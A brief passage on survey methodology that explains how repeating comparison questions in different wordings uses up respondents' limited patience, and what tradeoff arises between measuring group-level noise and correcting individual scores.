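All these changes use up respondents' patience. Flanigan and Si think a few tens of comparisons per person is realistic. If an analyst with 30 questions repeats six in the same wording and asks those six again in another wording, she can cover only 18 different cases. She could cover more by giving the repeats to only a random quarter of the respondents. That would show how much noise and wording affect the group, but it wouldn't let her correct any one person's scores.
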